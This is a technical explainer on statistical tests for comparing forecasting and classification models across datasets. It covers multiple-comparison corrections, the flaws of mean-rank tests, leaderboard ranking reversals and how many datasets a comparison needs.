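Now suppose that A is a new model, and that the researcher planned from the start to test whether it beats B, C and D. This named-model comparison needs three tests instead of six. Holm's procedure compares the p-values 0.004, 0.004 and 0.049 with thresholds of 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. All three are below their thresholds, so A is significantly better than every other model, though the result for B is only just significant. The Bonferroni correction would use 0.0167 for all three tests, and A's advantage over B would not be significant. With ten models, naming one in advance reduces the number of comparisons from 45 to nine.

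In Demšar's C4.5 example, the same results give no, one or two significant differences, depending on the planned comparisons and the correction. On those 14 datasets, the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any of the four versions. If the researcher had planned only to test whether tuning improves on the default version, the Bonferroni–Dunn test would lower the critical difference from 1.25 to 1.16. The version with both settings tuned is 1.18 places ahead of the default, which is significant, while the version with only m tuned is 1.14 places ahead, which is not. Holm's procedure finds both significant, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.019 against thresholds of 0.017 and 0.025.

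*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which links time series with language descriptions, shows how to state a plan for correcting multiple comparisons. Its main family consists of ten comparisons between its own model and ten outside baselines, all of which are significant under Holm's procedure. It reports further comparisons with ordinary confidence intervals and labels them secondary and uncorrected.

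A researcher who chose A only after seeing that it had the lowest error cannot correct for just three comparisons, because B could have come first on other datasets, and the researcher would then have run different tests. When all the models are equally good, choosing the best one afterwards and correcting only for its comparisons with the others gives at least one false positive about 8% of the time with four models and about 15% with ten, instead of at most 5%. Only the correction for all six pairs is valid here, and with it the test does not show that A beats B.

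*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) estimates how much such selection inflates the top scores on language model leaderboards. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software engineering tasks, and two of its 173 entries shared first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and ranked the entries again, and estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The leading score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They also ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. Adjusting for the estimated inflation reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

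Someone who proposes a new model can usually name that model as the candidate, because the purpose of the paper is to test it. This only works if they settled on the exact version before seeing its scores on the test datasets.

### What García and Herrera added

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, considered the Nemenyi test too conservative and described more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of models. Their version of the Nemenyi test applies Bonferroni's correction over all pairs, which is slightly stricter than using the critical difference. They also warned that repeating the named-model analysis with a different named model each time may fail to control the family-wise error rate.

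Two of the procedures use the fact that the comparisons are logically connected. If A differs from B, then C cannot be equal to both, so at least one more pair must differ. Among three models, there can therefore be three equal pairs, one or none, but not two.

Shaffer's static procedure loosens Holm's thresholds by counting how many pairs can still be equal once some differ. With four models and six pairs, if one pair differs, at most three of the others can be equal, which happens when three models are the same and the fourth is different. The second threshold is therefore 0.05/3 instead of Holm's 0.05/5.

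The Bergmann–Hommel procedure lists every set of pairs that could all be equal at the same time. If the smallest p-value in a set exceeds 0.05 divided by the number of pairs in that set, the procedure retains all of those pairs as possibly equal. After checking every set, it declares the remaining pairs different. The number of sets grows from 14 for four models to 21,146 for nine, so the calculation quickly becomes slow.

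García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets. Their mean ranks were 2.10 for C4.5, 2.20 for naive Bayes, 3.12 for CN2, 3.25 for nearest neighbour and 4.33 for a kernel method. The procedures found different numbers of significant pairs out of ten:

| Procedure | Significant pairs | Adjusted p-value for naive Bayes and CN2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemenyi | 4 | 0.247 |
| Holm | 5 | 0.074 |
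| Shaffer | 6 | 0.074 |
| Bergmann–Hommel | 8 | 0.038 |

The last procedure separates the classifiers into two good ones, two middling ones and a poor one, whereas the others leave overlapping groups. In a further experiment, García and Herrera repeatedly drew ten datasets out of 50 and counted how many hypotheses each procedure rejected. Bergmann–Hommel rejected the most, followed by Shaffer, Holm and Nemenyi. García and Herrera did not know which classifiers truly differed, so we cannot tell from the counts how many rejections were correct. But all four procedures keep the family-wise error rate within 5%, including those that reject more.

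García and Herrera (2008) advise against the Nemenyi test, consider Holm's procedure adequate when there are many datasets relative to the number of models, and strongly encourage Shaffer's procedure. They reserve the Bergmann–Hommel procedure for when the differences between models are small. They also recommend reporting adjusted p-values instead of only whether each difference is significant.

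A's advantage over B in the example is still not significant with the more powerful procedures. Its adjusted p-value is 0.146 with both Holm and Shaffer, and 0.098 with Bergmann–Hommel. The logical argument behind the Shaffer and Bergmann–Hommel procedures holds only if two models equal to a third are equal to each other. This is true of mean ranks, which García and Herrera tested, but it can fail for Wilcoxon tests when the differences in score are skewed, so Holm's procedure is safer there.

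### False discovery rate

Controlling the family-wise error rate becomes very strict when there are hundreds of comparisons. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995. It is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. Suppose a company tests 1,000 pairs of models, 100 of which really differ, and the tests detect 80 of these. At an uncorrected 5% level, about 45 of the other 900 pairs will also appear significant, so about 36% of the 125 reported differences will be false.

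The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the declared differences to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values of the m comparisons and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m. That pair and all pairs with smaller p-values count as different. In the example, A and B would need a p-value of 0.033 or less. Theirs is higher, so the procedure declares the same three differences as Holm's.

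Controlling the false discovery rate is the better aim when there are many comparisons and a false positive does little harm. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, an online notebook on statistics, gives the example of a brain scan with about 16,000 small regions, where wrongly including one or two among the responsive ones is probably harmless. In forecasting, the equivalent is screening hundreds of models for a shortlist that a company will then test on its own data. It is a poor aim for a paper whose conclusion depends on one comparison, because the rate applies to the whole list of significant results, and the false positive may be the win over the strongest rival.

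Adding weak baselines also makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure more lenient. If a fifth model loses to the other four on every dataset, the threshold for comparing A and B rises from 0.033 to 0.040, while Holm's stays at 0.017.

Most papers in Demšar's field compare fewer than ten algorithms, so controlling the family-wise error rate causes an acceptable loss of power and gives a simpler guarantee than controlling the false discovery rate. This is a better reason to prefer it than the one Demšar gives, which is that researchers would have to decide how high a false discovery rate to accept. The 5% limit on the family-wise error rate is also a convention.

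### Comparisons that no correction sees

A correction covers only the p-values the researcher enters. Most forecasting studies involve many other comparisons, some of which appear in the published tables. *Timesynth* applies Holm's procedure within each metric, so its correction does not account for the number of metrics. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto describe two metrics and four horizons as usual in long-horizon forecasting. This gives each model eight scores per dataset, and someone who wants a win can choose among them after seeing the results.

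The choice of horizons alone can decide which model wins. Brigato and colleagues took six datasets with four horizons each and removed one horizon at a time, leaving three, a number that would look normal in a paper. TimeXer had the lowest average error when they removed either the 96-step or the 192-step horizon, DLinear when they removed 336, and iTransformer when they removed 720.

Choosing which datasets to report offers the same freedom. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses "cherry-picking" for any selection of a few unrepresentative datasets, deliberate or not, and finds that it can distort a model's apparent performance even when the number of reported datasets grows. In the example table, A has a lower average error than B across all ten datasets, but B is ahead in four of the 210 possible selections of four datasets, such as 2, 3, 5 and 6.

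Variants of the researcher's own model are harder to count because papers rarely report them. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a model, all exactly as accurate as the baseline, and compares each with the baseline using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one version appears significantly better is about 40%.

*GIFT-Eval* (2024), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, ran 15 tuning trials for each deep learning model on each of 97 test configurations. Test scores remain a fair measure after such tuning as long as researchers choose among the trials using data from before the test period.

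A very small p-value does not rule out selection among variants. *TimeFilter* (2025), which proposes a forecasting model, reports a p-value of 4.66 × 10<sup>−10</sup> against the second-best model, Leddam. The runner-up is a fair choice because the strongest competitor is the hardest to beat. The reported p-value is 2/2<sup>32</sup>, which the Wilcoxon test gives when one model wins all 32 rows of a table. The test therefore probably treated eight datasets at four horizons as 32 independent observations. With eight rows, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.008. Neither p-value accounts for how many versions of TimeFilter came before the published one.

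Automated research makes this worse because a program can test variants far faster than a person. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers a system that proposes improvements to a classifier and tests each against a baseline. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 23%. In a simulation with 2,000 proposed improvements, 41% of the reported discoveries were false. However, an automated system can log every test it runs, so a correction can cover them all.

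Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that a proper correction would have to include every variant that human researchers tried and discarded. They consider this infeasible and conclude that correcting at all is probably fruitless. They also doubt that p-values are informative about new datasets when researchers developed their models on the benchmark, and prefer to treat them as descriptions of how far apart two sets of scores are.

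Correcting for nine visible comparisons is still useful because it deals with the error from those nine, even if it leaves the error from 20 discarded variants. Researchers can avoid the error from discarded variants, even without a record of them, by developing the model on one group of datasets, fixing the final version, and then testing it once on datasets from other sources. Where that is impossible, tests such as the Reality Check can account for the search through variants, but only if the researchers have kept the scores of every variant.

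### Which tests form a family

Every correction depends on m, the number of tests in the family, and the researcher has to choose which tests to include. The family could be the pairs in one table, all metrics, or every test in the paper. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports results for two families declared before the p-values were examined. One contains all pairs on the leaderboard, and the other contains only pairs of neighbours in the ranking. With ten models, these families have 45 and nine tests.

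Rubin (2024), in *Redundant Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that many corrections are unnecessary. With three tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 14.3%, but the probability of a false positive in any particular test is still 5%. Rubin therefore argues that researchers need the correction only when they draw a joint conclusion from at least one significant result, such as "A differs from B, C or D", and not when they draw a separate conclusion about each pair, even with millions of pairs. The paper cites more than 20 publications that support this view. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) extends the argument to tests that researchers ran but did not report.

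Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reach a similar position for a different reason. They object that a correction makes the significance of the difference between two models depend on which other models are in the table. For example, A may be significantly better than B when the table contains only those two models but not when it also contains C and D, even though the results for A and B are the same in both cases.

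They demonstrated this with published results for 23 time series classifiers, which assign whole series to categories, on 108 datasets. They took four of them, DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiRocket, and added four others in every possible combination. Each time, they ran Wilcoxon tests on all pairs with Holm's correction and noted which of the original four differed significantly. The 3,876 combinations produced four different patterns, and the most common occurred in fewer than half of them. The scores of the four classifiers, and hence their uncorrected p-values, were the same throughout. (Mean ranks have a similar weakness, but it is separate from the correction.)

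An author can exploit this instability to claim that a new model is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one, by adding models to the comparison until the difference is no longer significant. Under Holm's procedure, the added models need to be close competitors, because pairs that clearly differ are rejected first and do not tighten the threshold for the rest. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also ask why researchers should worry more about false positives than about the real differences that corrections hide.

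Rubin's arithmetic is correct, and a company that only has to choose between A and B can use the p-value of 0.049 without correction. Uncorrected p-values are less helpful in a results table, because readers look for the significant pairs among the 45, and authors put those in the abstract. The 5% error rate applies to each test before anyone has looked at the results, not to tests picked out because they were significant.

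The need for correction depends on whether the results could have determined which comparison received attention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, follows this rule. It treats tests as a family if the researcher could have picked the best result from among them, so it corrects across a set of interventions compared with the same baseline, but not for a single comparison fixed in advance.

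Applying this rule takes judgement. Brigato and colleagues tested all 15 pairs among six models without correction and highlighted iPatch's win over iTransformer. If they chose that pair because it stood out among the 15, Bonferroni's correction raises its exact p-value from 5.7% to 86%. But they had built iPatch as an upgrade of iTransformer, so one could argue that they had planned this comparison and it needs no correction.

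The rule also explains why some joint claims need no correction. Suppose the researcher named A in advance and wants to claim only that it beats all three other models. Every test must succeed to support that claim, so adding tests makes a false claim less likely. The largest of the three p-values is 0.049, which is below 0.05, so the claim holds without correction.

The objection about other models in the table still holds for anyone combining evidence from several papers, because two papers with identical scores for A and B can reach opposite verdicts if one included more models. Authors can address this by publishing the uncorrected p-value for every pair next to the adjusted one and stating which comparisons they had planned. Readers interested only in A and B can then use the uncorrected value, and readers who want to know which of the listed differences to believe can use the adjusted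 one.

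## How the other models entered change the verdict

In Holm's procedure, the other models affect the verdict on models A and B only by changing the significance threshold. In tests based on mean ranks, such as the Nemenyi test used in critical difference diagrams, they also change the measured gap between A and B, even though the scores of A and B stay the same.

On one dataset, the difference between two models' ranks is one plus the number of other models whose scores fall between theirs. On dataset 4 of the example table, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.72, and they are two places apart because C's score of 0.71 lies between them. Over the ten datasets, the average ranks of A and B differ by 0.6 when they are the only models, 0.5 when D joins them, 1.0 when C joins instead, and 0.9 when both do.

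### Entering a copy of a model

Suppose A's developer also enters a slightly worse version of A, with an error 0.001 higher on every dataset, and then a second one with an error 0.002 higher. The mean ranks change as follows:

| | Four models | One copy of A added | Two copies of A added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| First copy | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second copy | – | – | 3.4 |
| B | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
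| C | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| D | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Critical difference | 1.48 | 1.93 | 2.38 |
| Significantly worse than A | D | C, D | B, C, D |

With one copy, the gap between A and C is 2.2, above the critical difference of 1.93, so A now tests as significantly better than C. With two copies, the gap between A and B is 2.5, above the critical difference of 2.38, so A also tests as significantly better than B. The copies add no information about how A compares with B or C.

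The first copy ranks directly behind A on every dataset. It pushes B down one place on the eight datasets where A beats B, and leaves both ranks unchanged on the two where B beats A. Each copy therefore adds 0.8 to the gap in average rank between A and B, while the critical difference grows by only about 0.45.

B's developer could do the same. Adding five such copies of B, each 0.001 worse than the one before, would give B a mean rank of 2.3 and A one of 2.4. B would then rank ahead of A, although A has the lower error on eight of the ten datasets.

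With more datasets, copies can even produce a significant difference between two models that beat each other equally often. Suppose A and B each win 15 of 30 datasets. Adding two slightly worse copies of A gives A a mean rank of 1.5 and B 2.5. The critical difference for four models on 30 datasets is 0.86, so A is significantly better than B under the Nemenyi test.

This can happen without intent to deceive, because papers that propose a model often include simplified versions of it to show which parts matter. Benavoli and colleagues warn about this case in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, the standard criticism of these tests. The new model ranks just behind the existing algorithm when the existing one wins, but all its weaker versions rank between the two when the new model wins.

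### Equal models declared different, and different models missed

Benavoli and colleagues constructed two further examples. In the first, five algorithms have the following accuracies on 20 datasets, where higher is better:

| Algorithm | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 4.0 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 4.5 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 2.5 |
| E | 65 | 90 | 1.5 |

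A and B have the same average, and each beats the other on ten datasets by the same margin. The t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test all give a p-value of 1. But on the first ten datasets, C, D and E all score between B and A, so A ranks four places behind B. On the other ten, no model scores between them, so B ranks only one place behind A. The gap in mean rank is therefore 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of 1.4, so B is significantly better than A under the mean-rank test.

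In the second example, adding models hides a real difference. Across datasets, A's scores average 0 and B's average 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 datasets, the sign test detects that B is better with a power of 0.94. Benavoli and colleagues then added C, D and E, with averages of 5, 6 and 7, and tested the gap in mean rank between A and B. The power fell to 0.046, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

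C, D and E almost always score higher than both A and B, so they don't change the gap in mean rank between A and B. But the standard error for k models and N datasets, √(k(k + 1) ÷ (6N)), is √5 times as large with five models as with two. B has to win 15 of the 20 datasets to pass the sign test, whereas the test on mean ranks requires a gap of 0.98, which B can normally reach only by winning all 20. With the Nemenyi correction, the threshold would be 1.36, and 20 wins would not be enough, because B would be only one place ahead of A each time.

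The formula is wrong for these cases because it assumes that every order of the models is equally likely. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, researchers run the post-hoc test only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption.

The Nemenyi test can also produce more than 5% false positives. Suppose A does best on half of all datasets and B on the other half, while C always scores between them. A and B are equally good overall, but their ranks always differ by two places, which makes the gap in mean rank more variable than the formula assumes. With 30 datasets, the test would wrongly declare A and B different about 10% of the time. Running the Friedman test first does not help, because it rejects equality in the same cases.

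### Seven classifiers on 54 datasets

Benavoli and colleagues checked whether this happens with real results by comparing seven classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of them were naive Bayes and a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. When they tested this pair with a decision tree (J48) and AODE, the pair's mean ranks differed by 0.76, more than the 0.66 needed for significance. When they replaced AODE with a variant of J48, the difference fell to 0.61 and was no longer significant.

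They then repeated the test with every possible choice of the other models. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes was significant in seven of the ten sets of four classifiers, nine of the ten sets of five and three of the five sets of six. The verdict depended on the other classifiers for only four of the 21 pairs, so the problem mainly affects pairs whose gap is close to the significance threshold, which are often the pairs a paper is about.

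They instead recommend a test that uses only the scores of the two models being compared, with a correction for the number of comparisons. They suggest the Wilcoxon test if the differences are roughly symmetric, and the sign test otherwise. For naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 whichever other classifiers are present. The strictest Bonferroni threshold for seven classifiers is 0.0024, so the difference is significant in every set of classifiers.

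### What pairwise tests leave unsolved

In the example table, the Wilcoxon p-value for A against B is 0.049 with or without the copies of A. Holm's adjusted p-value still changes, because every copy adds comparisons. It rises from 0.146 with four models to 0.195 with one copy and 0.244 with two. The copies no longer help A's developer, and all other verdicts among the original four models stay the same. (A also beats its own first copy with a p-value of 0.002, since it is ahead on all ten datasets, if only by 0.001.)

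Mean ranks can still mislead when a diagram uses them to order the models but draws its bars from Wilcoxon tests. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show this with published results on 108 datasets. In one set of time series classifiers, InceptionTime, a neural network, ranked ahead of DrCIF, which uses features of intervals within each series, but the difference was not significant. When they replaced a weaker neural network in the set with a weaker interval method, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime and the difference became significant.

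Entering a deliberately weakened version of DrCIF, instead of a weakened version of its competitor TS-CHIEF, produced the same kind of reversal. Here the order changed because of the mean ranks, and the significance changed because of Holm's correction. The Multiple Comparison Matrix, proposed in the same paper, avoids both effects by ordering models by average score and showing uncorrected results for each pair.

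Pairwise tests also don't always produce a ranking. If three datasets rank the models A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B on two datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Someone who needs a single ranking has to combine the results in some other way.

In voting theory, it is a known problem that the order of two candidates can depend on who else is running. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats datasets as voters and models as candidates, so Arrow's theorem about elections applies to leaderboards with three or more models. No rule that uses only the rankings on each dataset can always produce an overall order, respect unanimous results, avoid letting one dataset decide everything, and keep the order of two models independent of the others. A leaderboard that uses such a rule must therefore give up at least one of these properties,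 and most give up the last.

### Leaderboards that change order without new results

Sikder and Pillutla measured how often this happens on public forecasting leaderboards. They went through the version history of four leaderboards and skipped any update that changed the evaluation data. At each remaining update, they counted the pairs of models that swapped order, among models that had been in the top ten and whose result files had not changed.

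| Leaderboard and rule | Updates | Updates with a reversal | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, mean rank | 141 | 14 | 20 |
| fev-bench, win rate | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronos Benchmark II, mean rank | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| TIME, mean rank | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 226 | 31 | 43 |

About one update in seven reversed at least one pair of models, although nobody had rerun either model. The 13 reversals on TIME changed a column of the table but not the displayed order, because TIME sorts its models by geometric mean.

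On 7 September 2026, three unrelated organisations submitted models to GIFT-Eval, and nothing else changed. The mean ranks of three existing entries moved as follows:

| Entry | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | 20.59 | 22.24 | 4 | 7 |
| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 | 5 | 6 |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | 22.15 | 6 | 5 |

Adding a model raises each existing model's mean rank by the share of tasks on which the new model beats it. The figures therefore imply that the three newcomers beat limix_moe on 55% of the tasks on average, but Falcon-Agent on only 43%. These percentages measure how the two models compare with the newcomers, not with each other.

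Several versions of one model can have the same effect. On 30 April 2026, GIFT-Eval received five sizes of the model Toto-2.0 at once. Migas-1.0 fell from seventh to tenth place, and Synapse, which had been directly behind it, took seventh. Sikder and Pillutla also tested the extreme case by adding a copy of one entry with every error multiplied by 1.000001. This reordered the top ten for 42 of the 128 entries they copied on GIFT-Eval and for eight of the 40 on fev-bench.

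All of these reversals involve small gaps. Before the September update, limix_moe and Falcon-Agent were 0.26 places apart, while the smallest difference that GIFT-Eval can reliably detect is 6.8 places. A reader who already regarded the two as tied would have had nothing to revise. But a result cited as "fourth place on GIFT-Eval" can change within a week for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Mean rank, win rate and Bradley–Terry scores

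Switching from mean rank to another common relative score does not solve the problem. In an appendix to the fev-bench paper, Shchur and colleagues prove that three such scores always put the models in the same order if every model runs on every task.

The average win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. If a model has rank r among k models on a dataset, it has beaten k − r of the k − 1 others. Averaging over the datasets gives

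win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

In the example table, A won 26 of its 30 comparisons, a win rate of 87%. The same figure follows from its mean rank of 1.4, as 1 − 0.4/3. A lower mean rank always means a higher win rate, so both put the models in the same order. Gordienko and colleagues note that the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot, also produces this order.

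Bradley–Terry scores, also known as Elo scores, measure each model's strength on the assumption that the probability of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The usual fitting method sets the strengths so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A stronger model is expected to win more often against the same opponents, so the model with more wins must have the higher strength.

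If some models have missing results, the three scores can differ, because a model that only ran against weak competitors may have a high win rate but a modest strength. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) lists handling missing results among the goals of a comparison method. But a model's strength still depends on which others are present. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that, on leaderboards that rank language models by head-to-head contests, the presence of other Claude models moved Claude 3 Sonnet up two places. One of the Gemma models also gained two places from the presence of other Gemma models.

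### Averaging error ratios instead

To make the order of two models independent of the others, a leaderboard can score each model against a fixed baseline. For each task, it divides the model's error by the baseline's error, and then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks:

score = exp(average of ln(model's error ÷ baseline's error))

*fev-bench* subtracts this geometric mean from 1 to get the skill score, with a seasonal naive forecast as the baseline. A skill score of 30% means the model's error is on average 30% lower than the baseline's. In a geometric mean, an error half as large as the baseline's and one twice as large cancel out. Choosing another baseline divides every model's geometric mean by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

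With D as the baseline in the example table, the skill scores are 19.2% for A, 14.4% for B and 12.6% for C. Adding copies of A does not change these scores. On the leaderboards that Sikder and Pillutla examined, the geometric mean did not reverse the order of any pair of models, as its definition guarantees.

The drawback is that a single dataset can have a large influence. Suppose again that A had scored 0.30 instead of 0.60 on dataset 4. Its ranks would not change, because it was already first there. But B's error would go from 6% higher than A's on average to 14% higher, and dataset 4 would account for 86% of the variance in the comparison.

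Real leaderboards have the same problem. Sikder and Pillutla looked at the 45 pairs of models in GIFT-Eval's top ten. With the geometric mean, a single dataset out of 28 supplied more than half of the variance in 28 of the pairs. The most influential dataset had a median share of 61% and was usually a solar power dataset that contributes eight tasks. With mean ranks, the median share was 31%, and a single dataset supplied more than half in only three pairs.

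Most tests are unreliable in this situation. In Sikder and Pillutla's resampling check, their main test gave 5.2% false positives with mean ranks but 15.7% with the geometric mean. A t-test on dataset averages gave 8.4%. Of the four further tests they tried, only the exact Wilcoxon test on dataset averages met their criteria, with 5.6%. However, it tests whether one model is better on a typical dataset, not whether the displayed average differs.

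The two approaches can also give very different results for individual models. On fev-bench, measured by quantile loss, the statistical method AutoETS has a slightly higher win rate than LightGBM (33.0% against 31.8%). But its skill score is −26.8%, meaning its error is on average about 27% higher than the naive forecast's, while LightGBM's skill score is 21.0%. AutoETS evidently fails badly on some tasks, and the size of those failures affects the geometric mean but not the ranks. On GIFT-Eval, one entry is 43rd by mean rank and seventh by geometric mean.

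The choice of rule affects which models a reader would consider. Sikder and Pillutla could not separate GIFT-Eval's leader from two other entries by mean rank, and all three select or combine several forecasting models. By geometric mean, the leading group under the Wilcoxon test has 16 entries, including TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model that anyone can download.

### When relative standing is what the reader wants

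One could reply that dependence on other models is not a flaw, because a ranking describes how models compare with their competitors, which is what many readers want to know. Wainer puts the order of the algorithms first among the goals of a comparison, ahead of confidence in that order and the size of the differences. Demšar considers average ranks "a fair comparison of the algorithms".

Relative scores are also harder to manipulate by training a model on the benchmark's own datasets. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a model would have to be trained on to reach first place, assuming that this training makes it the best on those datasets. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 language tasks with results for 4,507 models. The median model would need 22 tasks under the average win rate, but only 13 under the ordinary average and 12 under the median score. Near-perfect scores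 on half of the tasks can give a model the highest average, but its losses on the other half still lower its win rate. They did not test the geometric mean of error ratios.

The reply is convincing when the models in the table are the ones the reader is choosing between. A company with a shortlist of six models may reasonably prefer the one that usually does best among those six. But a leaderboard contains whatever people have submitted, including five sizes of one model and entries the company could not use. If the leaderboard publishes its scores for each dataset, the company can remove the irrelevant models and recalculate the ranks for its shortlist. A leaderboard could also calculate every model's win rate against a fixed list of reference models. New submissions would then not change existing entries' scores, and the effect of any single dataset would be limited.

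The argument does not extend to a claim about two particular models. If the gap between the bars for A and B comes from a test on mean ranks, it describes their positions within one list of competitors, but readers will take "A is significantly better than B" as a statement about those two models only. An author who wants to make that claim can run a Wilcoxon or sign test on the two models' scores, which are already in the table.

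## How many datasets are enough

The Wilcoxon and sign tests use only the scores of the two models being compared, but with five or fewer datasets neither test can produce a significant result, even if one model wins on all of them. According to *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, papers that introduce forecasting models typically test them on three to six datasets.

### The smallest p-value a test can reach

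Under the null hypothesis, N datasets without ties have 2<sup>N</sup> equally likely patterns of wins, and one model wins everywhere in only two of them. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

2 ÷ 2<sup>N</sup> = 2<sup>1−N</sup>

The smallest two-sided p-value that an exact sign test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give when comparing two models is 0.25 for three datasets, 0.125 for four, 0.0625 for five, 0.031 for six and 0.016 for seven. A one-sided test halves these values, but it is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the scores.

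A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six datasets, one more than Demšar's minimum, although his table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant. The datasets must also be independent. The eight datasets that most long-horizon forecasting papers use come from only five sources, so a test that counts each source once cannot reach significance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the minimum. Holm's procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, so no pair can pass unless

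N ≥ 1 + log<sub>2</sub>(m ÷ 0.05)

| Models | Datasets needed to test all pairs | Datasets needed to test one model named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 47 | 16 | 11 |

These minimums apply to a model that wins on every dataset. With ten models and 11 datasets, a single narrow loss raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.002, above Holm's first threshold of 0.0011.

The t-test has no such floor, because its p-value also depends on how consistent the differences are. If A beat B by 0.050, 0.051 and 0.052 on three datasets, the p-value would be about 0.0001. That result depends entirely on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed, which can't be checked with three numbers. The Nemenyi test can also separate models on few datasets, because it is based on the possible orders of all the models instead of the outcomes for one pair. With 47 models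 on seven datasets, two models' average ranks must differ by about 29 places, out of a possible 46, to be significantly different.

### Forty-seven models on seven datasets

*Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* illustrates the problem. The paper describes comparing the average errors of 47 models on seven datasets with a Friedman test, followed by Wilcoxon tests on all pairs with Holm's correction. It concludes that twelve models trained across many series are significantly better than the traditional methods, such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which fit one series at a time.

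With seven datasets, the procedure cannot find a significant difference between any two models, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.016 and Holm's first threshold for 1,081 pairs is 0.00005. A p-value of 0.016 remains significant only when correcting for three or fewer comparisons.

In the published errors, no model beat exponential smoothing on all seven datasets, so none reached a p-value as low as 0.016 against it. (The paper used TBATS, a related method, instead for half-hourly electricity data.) The model with the best rank in the paper's critical difference diagram beat exponential smoothing on only four datasets, and a Wilcoxon test on the seven pairs of errors gives a p-value of 0.58 before any correction.

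The test may have used individual series as rows. The researchers left out the M4 competition data because its size would "dominate the results", but in a table with one row per dataset, M4's 48,000 series would make up only one row of eight. The other seven datasets contain 5,396 series, which is enough to make small differences significant. If the test did rank models on individual series, as *SETAR-Tree* did, then its result, like that of *SETAR-Tree*, gives little evidence of how the models would compare on an eighth dataset.

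### How large a difference the datasets can detect

Having more datasets than the minimum makes a significant result possible, but not necessarily likely. How many are enough depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. The resolution of a set of datasets is the smallest true difference that a test on them detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

It follows from the standard error (SE) of the gap between two models. With many datasets, a 5% test declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In 20% of draws, the measured gap falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. To pass the threshold in the other 80%, the true gap must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

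resolution = 2.80 × SE

With few datasets, both numbers come from Student's t distribution and are slightly larger. For models A and B in the example table, the standard error is 0.017 and the multiplier is 2.26 + 0.88 = 3.14, so the resolution is 0.055 in MASE.

The measured gap of 0.042 is smaller than the resolution but still significant in the t-test, because significance requires a gap of only 2.26 standard errors, or 0.039. If the true gap were 0.039, however, about half of all draws of ten datasets would give a non-significant result. Researchers planning a study should therefore use the resolution, and readers of a finished study can look at the p-value.

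The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so the number needed to detect a given gap is

datasets needed = N × (2.80 × SE ÷ gap)²

If the true gap between A and B is 0.042, the formula gives 13 or 14 datasets, and using the t distribution raises this to 16. Detecting half that gap would take more than 50. The sign test needs more datasets than the t-test. It needs about 50 to reach 80% power in the first section's example, where one model wins on 70% of all datasets.

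### When tasks share a source

These formulas require a standard error that allows for tasks from the same source. Sikder and Pillutla use an estimator called CR2, one of a family known as cluster-robust, which works as follows:

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on every task, and average the differences.
2. Subtract this average from each difference, and add up the remainders within each source.
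3. Divide each source's sum by √(1 − the source's share of all tasks). This corrects for the fact that a source with many tasks pulls the average towards itself, which makes its remainders too small.
4. Square the sums, add them, take the square root and divide by the number of tasks.

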